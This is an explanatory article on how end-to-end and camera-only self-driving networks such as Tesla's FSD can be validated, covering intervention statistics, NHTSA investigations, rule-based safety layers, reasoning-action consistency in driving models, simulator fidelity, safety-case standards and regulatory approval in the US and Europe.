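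If true, this would be a large gain for a camera-only system, and it would suggest that many of the earlier versions' errors came from the network rather than the cameras. But the first customers' impressions can't confirm it. Suppose ten of them each drive 1,000 miles without a critical intervention. That would happen 82% of the time if the true rate were one per 50,000 miles, but also 37% of the time if it were one per 10,000, which is only a fivefold improvement. Showing that the rate is no worse than one per 50,000 would take about 150,000 miles without a critical intervention.

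The number of interventions can also fall for reasons other than safer driving. Drivers who trust the software more may wait longer before taking over, and Tesla decides which interventions count as critical.

The "25x" figure also doesn't mean 25 times fewer crashes. People intervene when they think something bad might happen, and many of those moments would have ended harmlessly. At one intervention per 50,000 miles, an unsupervised car would match the human rate implied by the IIHS study only if no more than one in five interventions prevented a police-reported crash. Tesla could estimate that share by replaying the interventions in its simulator, but it has not published a result.

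### Traffic violations, school zones and staged tests

Traffic violations rarely cause crashes, so they can reveal dangerous driving before crash data do. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether supervised FSD runs red lights and drives into opposing lanes, in addition to its inquiry into driving in poor visibility. A distance sensor can't detect a light's colour, so adding one would not fix software that misreads a red light or fails to stop for it in clear weather.

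In a newer case, NHTSA received a petition on 23 September 2026 alleging that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant it (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The evidence so far is a complaint and three videos from social media, with no reported crashes or injuries. The case is at a much earlier stage than the visibility investigation. School-zone limits are hard to follow because they may apply only at certain hours or while a light flashes, so the car has to read a small sign and know the time.

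The Model Y's performance in NHTSA's 2026 driver-assistance tests is useful evidence against the strongest claims that relying on cameras alone can't work. Such tests stage a few set situations, such as a dummy pedestrian in the car's path, and a camera-only car that handles them must detect the obstacle and judge its distance well enough to respond. But the tests check emergency functions on a closed track, where engineers choose the speed, the light and the obstacle, so they cannot show how often FSD makes a mistake over thousands of miles of ordinary streets.

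## How can a driving network be checked before it drives alone?

Developers can check a driving network in several ways, but no single check shows that a car is safe without a driver. A rule-based layer that can overrule the network is one of the more promising, and it roughly halved pedestrian collisions in a simulator test. Written explanations are less reliable. One well-known model's path matched the direction given in its explanation less than half the time. US federal rules require none of these checks before a driverless car goes into service. UN and EU rules require an authority to review the evidence first, but they don't require lidar or radar either.

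### Tracing a mistake

Engineers can trace a modular stack's mistake through its log, but Koopman explains that this is harder with an end-to-end network. If the cameras show a person, a red light and another vehicle, and the car stops, the engineers don't know which of the three made it stop, or whether it reacted to something irrelevant, like a missing manhole cover. They also can't test the pedestrian detector and the traffic-light reader separately, so Koopman expects an end-to-end network to need far more validation data.

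Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy replied in 2025 that the network does not have to be opaque, because it can also output road boundaries, objects and occupied space. A second reply is that hand-written rules also have serious faults. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that engineers can spend years writing rules for rare situations without covering them all. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn add in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) that such rules can make a car overly cautious.

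A traceable fault can also go unnoticed until after a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, lidar and radar killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software's modular design helped federal investigators explain the crash. They found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

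### Showing what the network detects

The simplest check is to add outputs that show the objects and road edges the network has found. If the car hits a pedestrian who is missing from these outputs, engineers have good reason to suspect perception. If the outputs do show the pedestrian, they can look at planning instead.

This check is limited because the planner may not use what the drawing shows. With blank images as input, for example, VAD's detector found nothing, yet its path error on nuScenes rose only slightly. The planner can also react to something the drawing omits, such as a shadow that the object detector ignores.

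Mirzaie and Rosenhahn try to make the planner's features easier to interpret. They add a training penalty that pushes different features to respond to different parts of the image, so an engineer can see which regions contributed to a steering or braking command. Their single-camera model also had fewer infractions in CARLA. A highlighted pedestrian is only a clue, because the highlighting shows where the network responded but not what it inferred.

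### Does written reasoning match the path?

Some language-based models write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" before they output a path. The path may not depend on that sentence, so the sentence may not be the explanation Koopman says is missing. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, points out that some models produce the text and the path in parallel from the same image features.

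Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested models in which the text does feed into the path. In one test, they took scenes where a model had announced a move to the left or right, and checked which side its path ended on:

| Model | Path matched the stated direction | Share |
|---|---|---|
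| AutoVLA, first dataset | 187 of 202 scenes | 93% |
| AutoVLA, second dataset | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |

For NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models, the stated direction was about as informative as a coin toss. The test may be somewhat unfair, because a car that nudges right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left of where it started. But a bend would not explain why the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were only one centimetre apart in Alpamayo-1.5.

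AutoVLA's high score doesn't prove that its path follows from its reasoning. Researchers edited the reasoning text of AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 while keeping the images the same, and compared the effect with that of a harmless rewording. Deleting AutoVLA's text changed its path more than reversing the text's meaning did, so the presence of text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the content, but even the most effective edit moved its path only 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

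Better driving does not necessarily bring better explanations. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The paths often improved even where a human reviewer judged the reasoning equal or worse. The team then rewarded a model for reasoning that fitted the scene and stayed consistent from step to step. This made it 1.6 times as responsive to artificial rare events as a leading model, so training can strengthen the link between text and path.

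The model's written reasoning can help engineers find scenes worth investigating, but it is weak evidence about the cause of a crash unless they also show that changing the reasoning changes the path.

### A rule layer that can overrule the network

Another approach is to check the network's output against explicit rules, regardless of why the network produced it. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added a layer with five rules to TransFuser v6 without retraining it. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the layer replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't.

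Several of the rules rearrange the braking-distance formula to find the highest speed from which the car can still stop in the available distance. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop. If the network keeps driving towards a pedestrian, the rule overrides it when the gap shrinks to 12 metres, or earlier with a safety margin.

The team tested the layer on pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and the other uses unfamiliar ones.

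| | Network alone | With the rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar objects | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success, unfamiliar objects | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score, unfamiliar objects | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Runs with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Runs with an infraction for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The layer helped most where the network was least reliable, as a safety check should. The pedestrian figures probably represent 19 and 9 runs out of 300, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. The layer also caused delays. It can only slow the car or limit its steering, so when the network planned a path into oncoming traffic, the layer stopped the car but could not find a better route. The driving score barely changed because it penalises stalled cars as well as collisions.

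A more ambitious design hands control to a second planner. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) used one that applies traffic rules and calculates a risk for each part of the road. It cut collisions by 89% in CARLA scenes where other vehicles ran a red light. But the simulator gave the checking system some exact information, including other vehicles' speeds and lanes, that a real car would have to estimate.

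Rules can also be wrong. Sakhai and colleagues include one that lets the car drive on after 50 seconds at a red light, in case the network has misread the signal. Some real red lights last longer than that, so the rule could send the car through one. But an engineer can find this rule by reading the code, which is impossible for a learned behavior stored in millions of weights.

### When the rule layer uses the same cameras

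Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' layer acts only on the hazards that perception reports. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the pedestrian has stepped out from behind the van 20 metres ahead. The car brakes at 8 metres per second squared as soon as the rule takes over:

| Fault | Rules using the same cameras | Rules using radar as well |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects the pedestrian but plans to drive on | The car just stops in time | The car just stops in time |
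| The network places the pedestrian 50% too far away | The rule takes over 8 metres away, and the car hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h | The car stops if radar gives the right distance |
| Glare hides the pedestrian | The rule never takes over | The car stops if radar detects the pedestrian |

The camera-only layer corrects a bad plan but not bad perception. A second check adds much less protection if the same cause makes both checks fail.

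A vision-only car could give its rule layer a separate detection network that was trained differently. This second network might catch a pedestrian whom the main network had misread as part of a van, because the pedestrian is still visible in the image. It wouldn't help if glare had hidden the pedestrian in every frame.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' system used radar, which in one scene detected a wall painted to look like open road that the cameras had missed. The system limits false alarms by ignoring radar echoes far from the planned path. This is a promising answer to Elon Musk's complaint that radar adds noise, but it has so far worked only with simulated echoes, and a bridge directly over the road might still trigger a false alarm.

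### Estimates of uncertainty

A car could slow down or stop if it could detect when its network was likely to be wrong. One way to estimate this is to train several copies of the network from different starting values and compare the paths they produce. Wide disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine what the car should do.

However, copies can disagree when either choice is safe, such as waiting behind a parked van or passing it. They can also agree on a wrong answer, because they learned from the same recordings. If none of those recordings included a painted wall, every copy may treat it as open road.

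Janssen and colleagues prefer to judge the danger of each proposed path, partly because uncertainty measures often assume that a network is always reliable in some situations and always poor in others. But a path will still look safe if perception has missed an obstacle on it. Uncertainty estimates are probably most useful for choosing which scenes engineers should examine, and for prompting caution when the car can safely slow down.

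### Replaying altered scenes

Engineers can test more directly why a car stopped by using simulation. In Koopman's example, they could remove the person from the recording and run the network again, then put the person back and remove the red light. If each of the three possible causes is enough to stop the car, removing one at a time changes nothing, so the engineers would need to try all eight combinations. The number of combinations doubles with each added cause and reaches 1,024 with ten.

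In a similar test, Manalu and colleagues erased objects that a model had named as important. The model's new reasoning no longer included the missing object, which is encouraging, but its path did not always follow that reasoning.

Engineers can also add a simulated hazard to an ordinary drive, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van that the real car passed safely. Waymo shows a simulation in which its car avoids a vehicle going the wrong way. The simulation begins with a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar images. Running thousands of variations can show how much warning the car needs, but it won't reveal a danger that neither the engineers nor the generator included.

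The simulator also limits how far a scene can change. *Argus* (2026) notes that AlpaSim keeps the car within four metres of the recorded path because its reconstructed images are faithful only near that path. That leaves room for about one lane change, so testing an escape route that goes farther would need generated scenery.

### Do simulated results match the road?

A simulator test can fail a safe network or pass a dangerous one, so developers need to compare its results with real drives. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on a small scale. PilotNet steered a car from camera images along a 450-metre street in Munich at 20 km/h, then did the same in two simulated copies of the street. One used CARLA's ordinary graphics and the other used images reconstructed from the real recording.

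| | Failed runs | Share of the route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Real street | 0 of 3 | 100% |
| Reconstructed images | 0 of 3 | 100% |
| CARLA's graphics | 3 of 3 | 20–23% |

Anyone relying on CARLA's graphics would have rejected a network that could drive the street. The reconstructed version gave the right overall result, but the simulated car was outside the corridor of the real drives 67% of the time, by about half a metre on average. That difference matters on a street narrowed by parked cars.

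Newer simulators can come closer to reproducing how a planner behaves on real images. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave a planner both real images and simulated versions of the same frames. The endpoints of its four-second paths typically differed by 15 centimetres between the two versions, and it made the same decision to go or stop in 99.0% of frames. The other 1% need attention because they may include the frames in which a pedestrian is hardest to see.

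NVIDIA has compared simulated and real driving results as well as images. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replayed 138 real drives through junctions and 75 around bends in a reconstructed simulator. It measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the lane centre. For both measures, the correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

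The team used this to make real tests go further. If F̄ is the average real result, Ḡ the average simulated result for the same drives, and Ḡ′ the simulated average for a larger set, the improved estimate is

F̄ − b(Ḡ − Ḡ′)

where b depends on how closely the two kinds of result move together. If the real drives happened to be easy ones, the simulator shows this and the formula corrects for it. With 781 extra simulations, the 138 junction drives gave as precise an estimate of the average distance to other vehicles as 807 real drives would have given alone.

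This is good evidence that simulation can reduce the cost of measuring ordinary driving. It provides little evidence about severe crashes, which Luo and colleagues caution that averages may hide. Some of the agreement between simulated and real results also comes from replaying the same traffic. The simulation tested the same policy that had driven the real car, and a new version might leave the recorded path more often. For a four-legged robot, the team found a correlation of only 0.07 between real and simulated errors, so a simulator that works for one measure or machine may fail for another.

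Published comparisons of this kind are still uncommon. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) cites a review of 38 small-vehicle studies, few of which examined in depth how simulation differs from hardware. Wayve says early tests with its GAIA-3 simulator closely mirror road results, but the account in Autonomous Vehicle International does not report a correlation figure.

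### What a safety case has to show

A safety case brings these checks together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For the pedestrian behind the van, a developer might claim that the car avoids such collisions on Austin streets, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h. To support that claim, the developer needs separate evidence that the car detects the pedestrian early enough, brakes hard enough, and slows down if glare could be hiding someone.

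The structure helps reviewers find weak assumptions. For example, if the developer counts a rule layer as an independent safeguard, a reviewer can ask what happens if the layer uses the same cameras as the planner. In that case, the layer would not protect against some failures like those in the earlier table, and the developer would need another sensor, a lower speed or narrower operating conditions.

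UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, requires a safety case for autonomous products. The standard lists hazards and faults that the developer must consider, including those of machine learning, and calls for independent assessment. It also requires the developer to keep checking the safety case after release, so that a pattern of near misses on the road can lead the developer to revise an assumption made in the laboratory. It sets no maximum crash rate and does not prescribe sensors.

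ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers danger that arises even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera facing a low sun may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. Under the standard, developers must identify the conditions that trigger such failures, change the design or restrict its use, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also search for dangerous situations they don't yet know about, and consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic parts.

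An end-to-end network can in principle satisfy both standards, but it is hard to find enough evidence for each claim when engineers cannot test detection and planning separately. Road mileage alone is a poor substitute because deaths are so rare that measuring their rate requires driving very long distances.

### Approval in the United States and Europe

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall if it finds a defect. No federal standard sets a driving test for automated software. States can add requirements, and California issues permits for driverless cars.

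Tesla self-certified the Cybercab even though it has no permanently attached manual controls or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit on 3 September 2026, the day the car entered service. According to its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply. *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zoox had instead petitioned NHTSA and received its approval in July.

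NHTSA followed up with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. One concerns a standard that requires the brakes to be operated by a foot control. Rivers's *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked the entire response confidential. NHTSA is also rewriting some of the standards, but the existing ones apply until it finishes. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that eight sets of changes are under way.

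The audit could therefore find the Cybercab fully compliant without anyone having checked its driving network. NHTSA's notice doesn't mention the network, and the agency's investigation of Tesla's cameras in poor visibility is a separate case.

European countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle or system before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, including driverless ones. The authority reviews the manufacturer's safety evidence and arranges tests. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that its simulator is credible. The UN has drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, built around a safety case.

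Requiring an authority's approval lets an outside reviewer question the evidence before the public shares the road with the car. Approval doesn't guarantee that the car can handle a rare event, because it depends on how well the authority understands the network and which situations the authority tests.

These US, UN and EU rules set performance requirements for automated driving, and none of them requires lidar or radar. Under Regulation 157, for example, a system limited to 60 km/h must detect vehicles at least 46 metres ahead and respond when conditions such as bad weather shorten that range. A vision-only car can qualify if its maker can show that it does both.
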